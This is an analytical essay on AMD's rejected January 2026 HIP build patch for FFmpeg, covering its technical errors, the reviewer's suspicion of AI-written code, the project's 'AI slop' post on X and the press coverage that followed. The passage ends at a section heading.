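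In 2012, Google was already finding bugs without LLMs, and an FFmpeg developer fixed them. Big Sleep may find bugs with less effort, which makes the shortage of people to fix them worse. FFmpeg's best argument was about who should fix the bugs. The bug would have been there whether or not Google reported it, so asking Google to stop sending bugs was a much weaker demand than asking it to send a fix or help pay for one.

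### The vote on the X account

FFmpeg's MAINTAINERS file has at times named the people in charge of its Twitter account. Lou Logan gave up that job in June 2020 (Logan, 2020, *MAINTAINERS*). In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) changed how people could post from a shared account. Kunhya (2023), in *X (Twitter) Access*, asked whoever held the main login to delegate access to him and Derek Buitenhuis. Delegates post through their own accounts, and the holder of the main login can remove them.

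In January 2025 the project argued about whether to be on X. In *considering ffmpeg's twitter/x*, compn (2025) objected to a gesture that X's owner, Elon Musk, had made at a political rally and to his speech for the German party AfD, and did not think FFmpeg should be supporting Musk's projects or companies.

That autumn the developers discussed the conduct of FFmpeg's social media account. A critic had complained in a YouTube video that FFmpeg was hard to build into other software and that the account had been rude to him. The account kept replying that he should send patches. He had donated to the project and built his company's systems on its code, and he thought FFmpeg had a duty to listen to its large users. On 26 October Niedermayer called a seven-day vote on whether to revoke the delegated access to FFmpeg's social media.

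One developer who voted to keep it thought Kunhya was doing a good job. The developer found his style unconventional and confrontational, but thought that was how people got attention on social networks and that it kept FFmpeg from being a component everyone used without noticing. The developer also considered it normal for a volunteer project to ask for patches, and did not think a donation entitled anyone to special treatment. Donations paid for servers and the occasional trip or piece of hardware, and developers could not draw on the money freely.

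This fairly answered the idea that FFmpeg owed the critic a fix, but not the complaint about rudeness. The project's code of conduct covers how members treat outsiders, and someone can ask for a patch politely. The defence of the account's publicity was stronger. Kunhya said in the 2026 interview that the account's posts about assembly, the low-level language FFmpeg's developers use for their fastest code, had led the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to learn it.

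The posts about Google began four days after Niedermayer called the vote, so they did not cause it. But voting was still open, and anyone who had not yet voted could see the confrontational style being used against one of the world's largest companies.

The final count is unclear, but Kunhya kept his role. In May 2026 Lex Fridman still introduced him as "the man behind the now infamous FFmpeg account". When Fridman asked Kunhya whether he regretted any tweets, Kempf answered for him, "Don't regret anything."

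## What AMD's patch of January 2026 contained

Xiao, the AMD developer who proposed HIP for FFmpeg, dated his patch 26 January 2026, exactly three months after Niedermayer called the vote on the project's social media. The patch, titled "build: add amd hip sdk support for Windows", would have let FFmpeg's build system use AMD's software development kit (SDK) for HIP, which includes a compiler and other tools for people who write HIP programs. The patch contained no filter, encoder or decoder, so it would not have let anyone do anything new with a video.

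The mailing list's archive holds the first version of the patch. A careful reader can find several faults in it without an AMD card or a compiler, though FFmpeg's reviewers may not have raised the same ones. None of these faults shows whether a person or an LLM wrote the code, because human programmers also get names wrong and contradict their own manuals.

### The six files

The patch adds 745 lines and removes three.

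| File | Lines | Job |
|---|---|---|
| `compat/hip/dynlink_loader.h` | 307 added | Finds AMD's HIP library on a user's computer and connects FFmpeg to it |
| `compat/hip/hip_runtime.h` | 187 added | Defines the basic terms that HIP programs for the GPU use |
| `doc/build_with_hip_sdk.txt` | 91 added | Explains how to install the kit and build FFmpeg with it |
| `configure` | 76 added | Finds and tests AMD's compiler |
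| `doc/general_contents.texi` | 63 added | Adds a section on HIP to FFmpeg's manual |
| `ffbuild/common.mak` | 21 added, 3 removed | Sets the rules for compiling GPU programs |

The two new header files make up two thirds of the patch, and the documentation another fifth. The remaining 97 new lines are for the build system. Xiao also replaced three existing lines, which list tools and file types, with versions that add HIP's names.

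The longest file, `dynlink_loader.h`, is for connecting to HIP while FFmpeg is running. It looks for the HIP library only when a user wants a feature that depends on it, so FFmpeg would still start on a computer without AMD hardware, where a HIP filter would get an error code. That was a sensible choice, because a missing AMD library had crashed FFmpeg's AMF code a year earlier.

On Windows the library is `amdhip64.dll`. AMD's graphics driver had included it for years by the time the company released its Windows development kit, according to Nagy-Egri and Mészáros in *How to get full CMake support for AMD HIP SDK on Windows*. People who only wanted to run a finished HIP filter would therefore not have needed the kit. The loader also has a few lines for Linux, although the patch's title and instructions cover only Windows.

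Most of the rest of the file consists of lists defining more than 70 error codes, the kinds of data AMD's library works with, and 24 functions for jobs such as reserving GPU memory, copying data into it and starting a program.

### From source code to the GPU

Compiling a program means translating it from the language that people write into instructions for a chip. The patch laid out a path for doing this with AMD's GPUs:

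1. Someone who wants HIP support runs FFmpeg's configure script, the program that checks a computer's tools and decides which parts of FFmpeg to build. The command is `./configure --enable-hip --enable-nonfree`. The script gives AMD's compiler, `hipcc`, a tiny test program, a function named `hello` that receives some data and does nothing with it. If `hipcc` can't compile that, the script stops with an error.
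2. `hipcc` compiles each GPU program from a file whose name ends in `.hip` into one that ends in `.hsaco`. The second file holds finished instructions for an AMD GPU.
3. A small tool that FFmpeg already had rewrites the `.hsaco` file as C source code. The ordinary C compiler then builds that into FFmpeg, so nobody has to distribute the GPU program as a separate file.
4. When a user runs a HIP filter, FFmpeg opens AMD's library, passes it the stored program and starts it on the GPU.

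The patch supplied the rules for the first three steps and, in the loader, the functions for the fourth. But it contained no `.hip` file to compile and no filter to call the loader. Someone who followed the instructions would have ended up with practically the same FFmpeg as before.

The new text file includes instructions for checking the result by running `./ffmpeg -buildconf` and searching its output for "hip". That command lists the options used to build FFmpeg, so the search would find `--enable-hip` in any build made with that option, even if the program contained no HIP instructions.

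Xiao could have defended sending the groundwork first. FFmpeg tells contributors to split their work, so that if part B depends on part A but A doesn't depend on B, A "can and should be committed first". It may also accept unfinished code that is switched off, and `--enable-hip` was off by default. Ovchinnikov had split AMD's AMF work similarly in 2024, with a shared context first and the decoders and filters after it. But his reviewers received all the parts in one series, so they could see what the context was for. Reviewers of the HIP patch could see little more than that `hello` compiled.

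The patch names two CUDA filters as models for future HIP ones, `scale_cuda` and `yadif_cuda`, which removes the comb-like edges that appear when interlaced video from old television formats plays on a modern screen. It also mentions HIPIFY, AMD's tool for converting CUDA code to HIP. This was probably the most practical argument for the project, since FFmpeg already had CUDA filters to convert. Reviewers could have run a converted `scale_cuda` and compared its speed with that of `scale_vulkan`, which already scaled video on AMD's chips. Trying to compile the converted filter with the loader would also have shown Xiao the patch's clearest error.

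### The error in the loading macro

The error is in the part of `dynlink_loader.h` that looks up the 24 functions in AMD's library. Each lookup needs almost the same line of code, so the file uses a macro, which is a template that the compiler fills in before it reads the program properly. The main line of the template is:

```
ctx->name = (name##_fn)HIP_GET_PROC(ctx->lib, #name);
```

To load AMD's function `hipInit`, which prepares HIP for use, the file contains the line `LOAD_FUNC(hipInit)`. The compiler then puts `hipInit` wherever the template has `name`. The two hash marks join the word to whatever follows, which gives `hipInit_fn`. A single hash mark puts the word in quotation marks. `HIP_GET_PROC` is a macro too, and on Windows it stands for `GetProcAddress`, the Windows function for finding something in a library by its name. The compiler ends up with this:

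```
ctx->hipInit = (hipInit_fn)GetProcAddress(ctx->lib, "hipInit");
```

`hipInit` now appears three times, each time with a different purpose. In quotation marks, it is the name Windows looks for in AMD's library, and it is correct. `ctx->hipInit` is where FFmpeg keeps the function's address, and the header defines that correctly too. `hipInit_fn` should be a type describing what the function takes and returns, but the header doesn't define it. The type defined earlier in the file is `hip_init_fn`, with an extra underscore and a lowercase "i".

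A C compiler treats those two names as unrelated, so it would report `hipInit_fn` as unknown and stop. The other 23 functions have the same mismatch. For instance, the macro produces `hipMalloc_fn` where the header has `hip_malloc_fn`, and `hipGetDeviceCount_fn` where it has `hip_get_device_count_fn`.

A normal build would not have revealed this mistake, because a compiler reads a header only when another file includes it, and no file in the patch includes `dynlink_loader.h`. FFmpeg's regression tests would not have revealed it either, because the patch does not change the program's output. The configure script does add the other new header, `hip_runtime.h`, to everything it gives to AMD's compiler, including `hello`, so a similar mistake there would have stopped the process at the first step.

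Xiao could have fixed the error by renaming the 24 types, or by changing the macro so that each line gave the type's name separately, as in `LOAD_FUNC(hipInit, hip_init_fn)`. Compiling a one-line C file that included the header would have revealed the error.

The loader was the largest file in the patch, and nobody can have checked it by compiling a program with the version that Xiao submitted. He may well have run the configure script and built FFmpeg, and both could have succeeded. He may even have had a working filter that used a different version of the loader.

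### The description of the GPU

A second fault in the loader would have done more damage, because the compiler could not have caught it. The function `hipGetDeviceProperties` in AMD's library reports facts about a GPU, such as its name and memory size. The program that calls it sets aside a block of memory, called a structure, and the library fills it in, so both must use the same layout. Compiled C code finds each item by its distance from the start of the structure, not by its name in the source code.

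The loader contains its own version of this structure, with 37 fields. AMD's *hipDeviceProp_t Struct Reference* gives the official layout for HIP 5.5.1, one of the versions the patch was meant to support ("5.x or 6.x"). The first five fields match, but the patch's sixth field is `memPitch`, a limit on how the GPU copies memory, where the official layout has `maxThreadsPerBlock`. The official layout puts `memPitch` much later.

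After that, the positions no longer match. Suppose a filter needs the number of compute units in the GPU to divide up its work. On a 64-bit computer, the patch puts that number 348 bytes from the start of the structure. HIP 5.5.1 puts the compute mode there, which is a setting for how programs may share the GPU. The filter would read that setting as the number of compute units.

The patch's structure is also too small. It takes up 456 bytes on a 64-bit computer, while AMD's has two text fields of 256 characters each, for the GPU's name and architecture, which alone need 512 bytes. AMD's library would fill in the whole of its own structure and run past the end of the space FFmpeg had set aside, overwriting whatever FFmpeg kept next in memory. FFmpeg might then crash at once or go on working with damaged data. FFmpeg's rules specifically forbid code that crashes or otherwise causes undefined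 behaviour.

The problem could vary between versions of HIP. In HIP 6.0, AMD added more members to this structure, for textures, surfaces and device identification, and made other changes that affected compatibility with older programs. The patch includes a comment that newer versions may add fields, but its fixed copy of the structure has no room for them.

Nothing in the patch calls `hipGetDeviceProperties`, and a later filter might not have needed it. If one had called it, somebody would first have had to fix the macro. The code would then have compiled without errors or warnings, and the wrong structure would have been much harder to notice. Building FFmpeg with `hipcc` requires AMD's kit, which includes the official headers, so Xiao could have checked his version against them.

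### Conflicting settings and instructions

A HIP program compiled for one kind of AMD GPU does not generally run on another, so whoever compiles it has to choose a target, which AMD identifies by a code. The patch's description and manual require a GPU from the RDNA2 generation or newer, but the patch's default target is `gfx900`, which the manual gives as the code for the older Vega 56 and Vega 64 cards. AMD's *System requirements (Windows)* lists `gfx1030` for an RDNA2 card, the Radeon PRO W6800.

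Anyone who used the suggested command unchanged would have prepared GPU programs for a card that the patch itself excludes, though a note below the command explains how to choose another target. The manual's list of "Supported GPU Architectures" conflicts with the requirements too. It includes the Vega cards, which the requirements rule out. It also stops at RDNA3, although the requirements allow newer GPUs and AMD's list has an RDNA4 card with the code `gfx1201`. "RDNA2 or newer" was too broad for someone who wanted to build HIP programs. AMD lists the Radeon PRO W6600, another RDNA2 card, as able to run them but does not support its development kit on that card.

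GStreamer, another open-source project for video and audio, uses a simpler solution for its own HIP code. GStreamer's *hip* lets `hipcc` detect the GPU unless the person building the software names a target. This works best when the same computer builds and runs the program, as would usually have been the case with AMD's patch because of a licensing restriction.

The patch made `--enable-hip` require `--enable-nonfree`, the option FFmpeg uses for code whose licence conflicts with its own, such as Nvidia's CUDA compiler. According to FFmpeg's *configure*, programs built with this option "will be unredistributable", so people can build them for themselves but can't give copies to others. Projects such as VLC and OBS Studio, which distribute FFmpeg's code to their users, therefore could not have included the HIP filters.

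The patch's manual leaves out the option this rule requires, both in the command `./configure --enable-hip` and in its example with a custom compiler path. Either command would make the configure script stop. The commit message (the description stored with a change in the project's history) and the separate text file both include the full command.

FFmpeg had dealt with the same restriction for Nvidia's GPUs in 2019 by adding a second way to compile CUDA programs. It uses clang, a general-purpose open-source compiler, and a small header that an FFmpeg developer wrote. Combs (2019) explained in *cuda runtime* that the header contained no implementation code from Nvidia's kit, so users did not need `--enable-nonfree`. AMD's patch also includes a clang route, `hip_llvm`, and does not class it as nonfree, so this would have been the useful part of the patch for a project like VLC.

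The patch probably would not have worked as written. It runs clang with the option `-S`, which makes the compiler stop early and output assembly, a readable text form of its instructions. That suits Nvidia's GPUs, whose driver accepts programs in a text form and finishes translating them on the user's computer. AMD's `.hsaco` files are supposed to be fully compiled already. The build would have saved the text as a `.hsaco` file, and the error would have appeared only when AMD's library tried to load it. The test with `hello` would still have passed, because it checks only whether clang reports success.

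The manual also describes this route inaccurately. It implies that FFmpeg looks for clang when `hipcc` is not available. In the patch's code, the configure script tests clang whenever the user has not passed `--enable-hip`, even when `hipcc` is available.

Some of the remaining faults are small enough that most users would never notice them:

- The rules in `common.mak` compress the GPU programs if a setting called `CONFIG_HSACO_COMPRESSION` is on. The patch doesn't add that setting to the configure script, and FFmpeg 8.1 has no such setting either, so the compression could never happen. FFmpeg does have `shader_compression`, which it already used for CUDA programs. The filters would have worked, but FFmpeg would have been slightly larger.
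- The configure script's help text shows default values in square brackets. In the two new entries, the patch puts a backslash before the dollar sign, which tells the script not to replace the variable with its value. People reading the help would have seen the words `$hipcc_default` and `$hipccflags_default`. FFmpeg uses the backslash on purpose elsewhere, for `$FATE_SAMPLES`, because users need to see that name.
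- The script sets a variable called `HIPCC_C` to `-c`, then empties it further on. It does so whether or not the user has turned on HIP, so the first value has no effect.

Many of the contradictions come from repetition. The patch explains how to build FFmpeg with HIP in the commit message, the text file and the manual. The first two versions are nearly identical and tell people to install MSYS2, a set of open-source development tools for Windows. The manual instead lists Microsoft's Visual Studio as a requirement. A newcomer could reasonably wonder whether both were necessary. Although the feature did not yet do anything, FFmpeg's developers would have had to correct two documents if AMD had later changed its installer.

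### The comparison with FFmpeg's CUDA header

The second new header, `hip_runtime.h`, is based on FFmpeg's CUDA header, `cuda_runtime.h`, and mirrors its structure, according to a comment at the top. Much of it is identical line for line, including the rounding functions and the definitions of common data types (such as four numbers for a pixel's red, green, blue and transparency). The new tests in the configure script also closely follow the CUDA tests, with the names changed.

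There is nothing wrong with that. FFmpeg tells contributors to use an existing file as the template for a new file's licence notice, and to model new interfaces on similar existing ones. HIP resembles CUDA so closely that starting from scratch would have made the code harder to review. The differences between the two headers are more informative.

The CUDA header has grown from 131 lines to 192 in *cuda runtime* (rcombs, 2019), the version credited to Combs under the username rcombs. One of the longer parts deals with textures. A texture here is a picture in the GPU's memory that a program can read at any coordinates, including points between pixels. This is useful for resizing, because the new picture's pixels rarely line up with the old one's. The header's `tex2D` function contains the instructions that make the GPU read the picture and convert the result.

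The HIP header declares `tex2D`, giving the function's name and inputs, but doesn't include the code to carry it out. The comment above the declaration still describes it as a "simplified version for basic texture operations". A filter that called the function would fail to build unless the filter's author wrote the missing code. Combs had limited the CUDA header to what FFmpeg's filters used, so somebody converting those filters to HIP would very likely have needed `tex2D`.

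A GPU program also has to calculate which part of the picture to process. The GPU runs many copies of the program, called threads, and arranges them in blocks. If each block handles 32 pixels of a row, thread 5 of block 10 works on pixel 325 (10 × 32 + 5), counting from zero. The CUDA header reads these numbers from the GPU with short pieces of assembly. Nvidia's assembly doesn't work on AMD's GPUs, so the patch instead calls three functions that a comment attributes to the HIP runtime.

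But with `--enable-hip`, the configure script also passes `hipcc` the option `-nogpulib`, which leaves out its usual library of GPU functions. If that library contains the three functions, a real filter could not have determined which pixels to process. The `hello` program doesn't look up its position, so compiling it would not have shown whether a filter could.

In other respects, the HIP header offers more than the CUDA header it was modeled on. It has eight atomic operations, which let many threads change the same number without interfering with each other, while the CUDA header has one. It also adds a logarithm function and a way to print messages from the GPU for debugging, although its opening comment includes the word "Minimum". A future filter might have used all of this, but without one, reviewers could not tell which lines were necessary. FFmpeg asks for patches that are as small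 as possible.

The copyright notices also differ. The CUDA file names its author and the year 2019. Both of AMD's new headers credit "FFmpeg contributors" for the years 2024 to 2026, although neither file existed in FFmpeg before. Xiao or a colleague may have started work on them in 2024, or the year may be a mistake. The licence text below the notice is standard.

### The style of the code

The patch follows some of FFmpeg's conventions. It indents with four spaces, gives both new headers a suitable licence, and has a commit title in the required form, with the affected area followed by a short description. The message under the title covers installation at length but gives only one reason for the change, that HIP would allow GPU-accelerated video processing on AMD's chips. FFmpeg could already do that through Vulkan and AMF, but the message mentions neither.

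The most frequent style fault is attaching a pointer's asterisk to the type, as in `HIPLoaderContext* ctx` and `int* count`, which happens with nearly every pointer in the file. FFmpeg's CUDA header also breaks the project's rule, with `type* out`, and anyone who used that header as a guide could have picked up the habit there.

Names ending in `_t` are even more common in the loader, but nearly all of them come from AMD's HIP library, which uses `hipError_t` for an error code and `hipStream_t` for a queue of work. Programmers who know HIP would expect FFmpeg to use the same names. The CUDA header keeps Nvidia's `cudaTextureObject_t` for the same reason. The patch adds one such name of its own, `hip_library_t`, the type for an opened library, which does break the rule but would take a minute to fix.

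The patch's 24 function types have names such as `hip_init_fn` and `hip_malloc_fn`, but FFmpeg asks for type names in CamelCase, with each word capitalized and no underscores. AMD's interface did not require these names, because they exist only inside the loader. The macro also uses the wrong names for these types. Renaming the types to match the macro would have made the file compile, but `hipInit_fn` would still not have been in CamelCase.

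FFmpeg is less strict about long lines, suggesting a limit of 80 characters only where this makes the code easier to read. The loader defines the type for starting a GPU program on a single line of about 290 characters that lists 11 separate inputs, and almost any way of splitting it would have made it easier to read.

The patch's comments are uneven. The functions that open and close AMD's library each have a one-line explanation, as FFmpeg requires, but not in the format that FFmpeg's documentation tool can read. Other comments add very little, such as "AMD HIP SDK compilation rules" in `common.mak`, which appears above a rule that plainly compiles HIP files. The CUDA rule just before it has no comment. FFmpeg also asks for an explanation of every field in a structure. The patch explains none of the 37 fields that describe a GPU, though some, such as `accessPolicyMaxWindowSize`, are hard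 to understand without an explanation.

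## The review, the post on X and the AMD developer's reply

FFmpeg's reviewer also complained about the patch's comments. The complaint led to a short exchange, and the story reached X and the technology press within four days of the date on the patch.

### From the patch to the headlines

The patch in the pull request is dated Monday, 26 January 2026, early in the afternoon US Eastern time. The dispute was largely over by Friday, 30 January, when the gaming-site article *AMD Accused of Submitting Unreviewed AI-Style Code to FFmpeg* (GAIA, 2026) described the review, the post on X, the developer's reply and the rejection of the patch. GAIA added that AMD had been asked for comment. PCGamesN had asked AMD for comment, so its report had probably appeared by then.

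PCGamesN gave the fullest account. Its journalist selected the quotations from the discussion, and other accounts repeat the same few lines. The article did not date the events. The post on X included a screenshot of the reviewer's comment, so it must have come later, but the developer could have replied before or after the post. If he replied first, whoever wrote the post could already have read his explanation and his offer to change the patch, which would make the post harder to defend.

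PCGamesN called the reviewer Zhao Zilli, but the correct spelling is almost certainly Zhao Zhili. FFmpeg's list of maintainers includes a Zhao Zhili but no Zhao Zilli. The post on X gave the reviewer's handle as @quink_lamy, and in a log of changes from FFmpeg (2024), Zhao Zhili signed a 2022 commit with an email address that begins with "quink". Zhao helps maintain the code that connects FFmpeg to the video hardware in Android and Apple devices, and so was used to interfaces that belong to a single company.

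### The reviewer's request

Zhao's comment included the words "please ensure a thorough manual review of all AI-generated code before submission". Zhao assumed, without asking, that AI had written some of the patch. According to PCGamesN, Zhao then pointed out "unnecessary" comments and non-standard coding style, which could be signs that nobody had checked the code properly. PCGamesN did not list the lines, but the patch contains plausible examples of both, such as a comment announcing AMD's compilation rules directly above those rules, and asterisks attached to types.

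Zhao concluded that AI-generated code "tends to be verbose" and needs "the developer's own judgment and cleanup", but did not call for a ban. Zhao would apparently have been satisfied with a contributor who used an LLM, removed unnecessary code from the patch and understood the rest. This standard was close to what softworkz had proposed in 2025.

FFmpeg still had no rule on AI, but Zhao did not need one. The existing rules called for small patches in FFmpeg's style, and a reviewer could have made every reported complaint about this patch without mentioning AI. Mentioning AI gave the developer something to argue about besides the code.

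### The post on X

FFmpeg's account posted the screenshot with the words "Hi @AMD. FFmpeg developer @quink_lamy is not happy with your AI slop patches." PCGamesN identified the poster only as a team member with access to the account.

The post was harsher and broader than Zhao's comment. Zhao had written to one contributor about one patch, while the post was directed at the whole company and mentioned "patches", which readers could take to include the other code that AMD's developers had written for FFmpeg. The post also contained no request, whereas Zhao had asked the developer to go through the code by hand.

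Zhao's words in the screenshot at least made clear that by "slop" FFmpeg this time meant AI code that nobody had checked properly. But the post also included Zhao's handle, so anyone who disagreed knew whom to argue with. PCGamesN did not report whether Zhao had agreed to be identified.

### The developer's reply

PCGamesN quotes the AMD developer as replying, "From my practice, those steps […] are necessary." He added, "This is not related AI or human," and described it as "really my experience and my practices". PCGamesN took him to be defending the patch's extra comments and explanations, though he was happy to remove them.

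"Steps" is an odd word for comments in code, but the patch's commit message does list five numbered steps for installing the necessary tools and building FFmpeg with them. If the developer meant those, he was explaining why people needed the instructions, and his reply had no bearing on who wrote the 494 lines in the two header files. The words PCGamesN left out might show whether he did.

His next sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI had no part in the steps, or that people needed the steps regardless of who or what wrote them. He cites his own experience, which fits the first meaning slightly better. But a developer can decide from experience what instructions should cover and still have an LLM write them, so in this reply he neither admits nor clearly denies using AI.

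The AMD developer's reply to the review was reasonable, since he argued for the steps while offering to drop the comments. During the 2025 debate about AI, Kacper Michajłow wrote in *Introducing policies regarding "AI" contributions* that an unresponsive developer who cannot follow review comments or correct a patch causes the same trouble with or without an LLM. The AMD developer was responsive and willing to make corrections.

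Deleting the comments would have made the patch look less like AI output, but the loader would still have failed to compile. PCGamesN did not mention the compile error, or the loader's faulty description of the GPU, among Zhao's complaints. Zhao may have missed them, or the journalist may have thought them too technical to include.

AMD's position is unclear. PCGamesN asked the company for comment but did not report an answer. The developer described his own practices and did not say whether AMD lets its staff use LLMs for such work or has a colleague review their patches before they submit them.

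### How the story changed as others retold it

Open Source For You's *FFmpeg Enforces Human Review Standards, Pushes Back On AMD’s AI-Style Patch* said that the developer "denied using AI", then quoted the same ambiguous reply. GAIA likewise wrote that he said the comments and steps "were not the result of AI". Anyone who read only these versions would think the two sides flatly disagreed about the facts.

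Open Source For You also listed "weak optimisation" among the maintainers' complaints. PCGamesN had reported no such complaint, remarking only that people should check AI-generated code and that the code should ideally be well optimised. PCGamesN attributed the objection about Vulkan to "other commenters", who could have been anyone with an account on the site, but Open Source For You attributed it to maintainers.

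An anonymous blog post, *amd tried to slop up ffmpeg and got flattened*, misquoted Zhao. It replaced "before submission" at the end of the quotation with "before wasting our time", which turns a fairly polite request into a rude one. The blogger also mistakenly treated Zhao and @quink_lamy as two people and credited the post on X to @quink_lamy, although the post refers to @quink_lamy in the third person.

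PCGamesN's headline made the use of AI sound like the offence, although the article explained that using AI to write code was normal and that AMD was accused of not checking it. Both PCGamesN and Open Source For You repeated the phrase "enabling GPU-accelerated video processing" from the patch's description, but the patch contained no filter that could process a video.

GAIA's article went online with the raw markers of an unfinished table still in the text and AMD's name misspelled as "AMP". Nobody seems to have proofread it, whether a person or an LLM wrote it. Whether anyone checked AMD's patch is likewise a separate question from whether an LLM wrote it.

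### Why FFmpeg turned the patch down

FFmpeg rejected the patch "on technical grounds", according to PCGamesN. Commenters pointed out that FFmpeg could already use Vulkan to process video on AMD's GPUs, such as the RX 9070 XT. They could have raised the same objection to a flawless handwritten patch, so the rejection does not confirm that AI wrote the code. The objection is much more like the question Lynne asked about AMF in 2024.

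GAIA's article shows that the patch had been rejected by 30 January. None of the press accounts identifies who rejected it or closed the pull request, or says whether a maintainer closed it or the developer withdrew it after seeing the objections. GAIA placed the rejection after the post on X, but PCGamesN, which seems to have been GAIA's source, wrote only that the patch was "ultimately" rejected.

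The commenters were right about Vulkan, but HIP might have made the filters easier to write. AMD's HIPIFY tool can convert much of a CUDA program automatically, whereas a Vulkan version generally requires rewriting the part that runs on the GPU. If converting FFmpeg's CUDA filters took days and rewriting them took months, AMD's customers could have had the filters much sooner with HIP.

HIP also lets developers write programs for both AMD and Nvidia GPUs "from a single source code", according to slides from the GStreamer Conference's *AMD HIP + GSTREAMER* (2025). In October, three months before AMD's patch, Campbell and Yang (2025) presented the reasons for adding HIP to GStreamer in *Bringing AMD HIP into GStreamer*. Campbell worked for Veo Technologies, where he was leading a move to software that could run sports analysis and live streaming on both companies' hardware. So a project similar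 to FFmpeg had found HIP worth having, and at least one company had a practical use for it.

This patch would not have given FFmpeg that benefit, because it looked only for AMD's library and compiled programs only for AMD's GPUs. The converted filters would have sat beside the CUDA originals, so anyone who fixed a mistake in one copy would have had to fix the other as well. To have a single copy, FFmpeg would have had to replace its CUDA filters with HIP ones, which the patch did not propose. Vulkan filters already had that benefit, without the licensing restriction on AMD's compiler.

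The HIP patch also did not add anyone to FFmpeg's list of maintainers, so reviewers had no written commitment that AMD would look after the code. The list includes maintainers for FFmpeg's CUDA and Vulkan contexts, and AMD's Dmitrii Ovchinnikov for the AMF encoders.

FFmpeg has since put more work into Vulkan. Kempf explains that in version 9.0, the rewritten scaling library breaks each conversion into simple operations, such as reading pixels, rearranging them and changing their size. It can run the same operations on the CPU or, through Vulkan, on a GPU. This makes a separate set of HIP filters look less necessary than it did in January. It doesn't show whether HIP or Vulkan would be faster on an AMD card, but AMD's patch included no measurements either, and turning it down was reasonable.

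### Whether AI wrote the patch

An invented example shows how much a reviewer can learn from signs such as needless comments. Suppose that a sign appears in 80% of AI-written patches and in 30% of patches written by people, and that before looking, the reviewer thinks either origin equally likely. Out of 200 patches, AI would have written 100, and 80 of those would show the sign. So would 30 of the 100 written by people. The sign would appear in 110 patches altogether, and AI would have written 80 of them:

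80 ÷ (80 + 30) ≈ 73%

The sign has raised the probability from 50% to about 73%, which is a good reason to ask the contributor a question. But a reviewer who accused everyone whose patch showed the sign would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, so it is a poor basis for an accusation.

The answer depends heavily on the share of the project's patches that AI wrote. If that share were only 20%, the same sign would raise the probability that AI wrote the code to 40%, and the contributor would still be more likely to have written it personally. If the share were 90%, the sign would raise the probability to 96%, but the reviewer would already have been nearly certain.

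The starting estimate of how likely a professional programmer in 2026 is to have used AI should be fairly high. PCGamesN described using AI for code as "rapidly becoming standard practice", and the headline of Cawley (2026), *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, suggests how widespread it was by November. But that was ten months after AMD's patch, and a team can use AI for some of its code without using it for a particular patch.

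Several signs are more convincing than one if they are independent. In the example, a second sign with the same percentages would raise the probability from 73% to about 88% if it were unrelated to the first, but would add nothing if the same habit caused both. The AMD patch has needless comments and explains the build process in three places. Either an LLM or a programmer who likes to explain things would produce both signs.

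People also write bad patches without AI. A codec developer remarks in *FFhistory*, a blog post about FFmpeg's history on codecs.multimedia.cx, that poor patches are nothing new, and recalls that the project once almost accepted its first "organic slop". Some of what looks mechanical in AMD's patch can also be explained by the CUDA code it was modelled on.

FFmpeg's developers had been at least partly right about AI in the WHIP patch, but one case isn't enough to tell how often their suspicions are wrong. Jack admitted using AI, but a contributor who didn't use an LLM has no easy way to prove it. Doshi's warning about unmarked code also applied here, because deleting the comments, as the AMD developer offered to do, would have removed the most obvious signs of AI use.

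The patch does not mention an AI tool, but this means little because FFmpeg did not require contributors to disclose one. An LLM may well have helped with the patch, given how common such help had become, but the public evidence does not establish that it did, let alone whether it wrote all the code, only the instructions or just a few lines. Better evidence, such as earlier drafts or a record of the tools the developer used, would have to come from him or AMD.

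### Whether anyone had checked it

The 73% in the example would be the same whether contributors had carefully checked 75 of the 80 AI-written patches that showed the sign or only five, because the calculation uses no information about checking. A contributor may check a patch carefully and still leave in a comment that a reviewer finds unnecessary, or may delete every comment without testing the code.

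The errors in AMD's code are much better evidence. Nobody can have compiled a program with the submitted version of the loader, and a careful reader would have had a good chance of noticing that the patch's settings and instructions contradicted each other.

The developer may have checked part of the patch, but either it had not received the "thorough manual review" that Zhao asked for, or the review had failed. Zhao's criticism was therefore sound on this point, and would be even if the developer had written all 745 lines himself.

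### Whether FFmpeg should have named AMD

The pull request was already public, but FFmpeg's post drew the attention of AMD's customers and the press to a review that few people would otherwise have read. The post was written in the confrontational style that had led to a vote on the project's social media a few months earlier.

There is a sensible argument for complaining publicly. A review reaches the person who sent the patch, but AMD decides how much time its developers have for testing and whether a colleague looks at their work. Public embarrassment gives the company a reason to improve both. FFmpeg's volunteers have few other ways to put pressure on a large company. They can refuse its patches, but only after somebody has taken the time to read them. A public complaint may also persuade other companies to check their code before they send it.

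Projects like FFmpeg do have a growing problem with such patches. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reported on a survey by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The survey found that AI slop hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers now ranked burnout as their top concern. This supports the view that projects need to discourage careless patches, but it does not show that public criticism works.

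The main objection to the post is that it presented AI use as a fact when FFmpeg could not know it. The post was also more of an attack on an individual than it seemed, because anyone who looked for AMD's "slop" would find the developer's name on the pull request. The word "slop" is also hard to reconcile with FFmpeg's code of conduct.

The post may also have discouraged contributors from disclosing that they used an LLM. The easiest way to avoid similar treatment is to delete the comments that look like AI output, which takes a few minutes and leaves the errors in place.

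FFmpeg could have raised the matter privately first. Ovchinnikov had worked with the project for years, and someone could have asked him to speak to his colleagues. That might have achieved nothing, but it would have made a later public complaint easier to justify.

The developer kept contributing to FFmpeg after the post. The project's history includes two changes by him from 12 February, two weeks later, to code that lets filters run neural networks. One adapted it to newer versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The other fixed a fault that made FFmpeg hang forever because the network never ran. Without a statement from AMD, it is harder to tell whether the company changed how it checks patches.

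FFmpeg would have had a stronger complaint if it had told AMD that the longest file in its patch did not compile. Anyone could have confirmed this, and it would have embarrassed the company just as much. Calling the patch "AI slop" led people to argue about who had written it, which was the part of the accusation that FFmpeg could not prove.

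## AI-assisted code at FFmpeg and for AMD hardware after the dispute

On 2 March 2026, about a month after the dispute, FFmpeg accepted a filter from Xiao, the AMD developer whose HIP patch it had rejected. The filter, `deinterlace_d3d12`, uses Direct3D 12 to deinterlace video. `yadif_cuda`, one of Xiao's models for future HIP filters, also deinterlaces video. With the Direct3D 12 filter available on Windows, AMD had less need for a HIP version.

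### AMD's later patches and the fate of HIP

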